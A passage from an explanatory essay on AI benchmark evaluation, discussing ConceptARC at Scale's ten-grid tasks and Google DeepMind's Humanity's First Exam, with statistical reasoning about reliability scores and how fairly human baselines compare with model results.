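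The objection also depends on what the score is used to show. If the claim is that a model can solve puzzles of this kind, only correct answers matter, including those on new variations. But ARC's creator, François Chollet, presented it as a measure of a humanlike form of intelligence. If the claim is that a model reasons like a human, how it reaches its answers also matters, and using an unintended rule counts against the claim even if the rule is reliable.

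### Ten test grids per rule

More test grids make it harder for a fragile rule to succeed by luck. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a much larger set of 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids. A program builds every task from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action such as recolouring them. The researchers checked all the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. New tasks also reduce the risk of memorisation, because the original ones have been public since 2023.

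Only open-weight models were tested, using text grids. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right on average, with 83% on tasks about finding the centre and 33% on tasks about counting. But every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

The two figures are compatible because of how the successes are distributed across tasks. If Qwen had a 63.5% chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would get all ten right on only 1% of tasks. A much higher rate would mean it had found a dependable rule for some tasks. The remaining tasks are harder to interpret, because a model will fail on some grids whether it has a fragile rule or has the right rule and makes slips. If it applied the right rule without error on 90% of grids, it would complete all ten on 35% of tasks. The strict score can't distinguish these two cases, but comparing the failed grids with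 what a suspected fragile rule would produce might.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the tasks. Tasks that involve the same operation, such as moving or removing an object, had similar representations even when their rules and scenes were very different. The representations grouped less clearly by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as inside and outside. This suggests that the models form real abstractions, though not the ones used to organise the benchmark. These results are weaker evidence about how the models solve the tasks, because a model can represent a similarity without using it to choose an answer.

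### Easy questions, answered every time

Matching people's average score also doesn't mean a model is as dependable as people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of dependability that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. The test has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions include an image and that 432 remain private, which makes those harder to memorise.

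The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The top five of the 18 models got 96 to 98% of single answers right but passed an average of 85.8% of the families. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

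Part of a drop like this is expected, because even rare errors add up over many answers. If Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did much better than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions. Visual perception errors, mostly about position or counting, accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. The 2025 models that struggled with ConceptARC's images had the same weakness, so it has persisted in newer models.

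The top five models could solve every family when they needed only one success in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues interpret the difference as a lack of reliability, not capability. In Firestone's terms, the models have the competence but sometimes fail to perform. That seems right for most of the questions, but for a counting question with only a few plausible answers, one success in four attempts may be luck.

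#### Whether people took the same test

The benchmark's makers chose the questions to be hard for models and easy for people. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each of the final original questions correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If their answers helped decide which questions to keep, that average is somewhat higher than new raters would score, as with WinoGrande's checkers.

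The top models beat the human raters on single attempts, 96 to 98% against 90.8%, even though the selection worked against models and in favour of people. The human figure covers only the original questions, while the models' figures include the variations. Faisal gives no human score for the variations or for repeated attempts, so the 85.8% can't show that models are less dependable than people.

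A rough calculation suggests that the score may not be poor by human standards. If people had a 90.8% chance of answering each of the four questions in a family correctly, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four right 68% of the time. Their actual score could be higher, because people who understand one question in a family will probably understand the others.

Asking people the same question four times would mostly test their memory. A fairer comparison would have new participants answer each of the four questions once, mixed in with questions from other families, and count a family as correct only if all four answers are right. Scoring the models under that rule would require no new runs, since Google DeepMind has already collected six answers from each model to every question.
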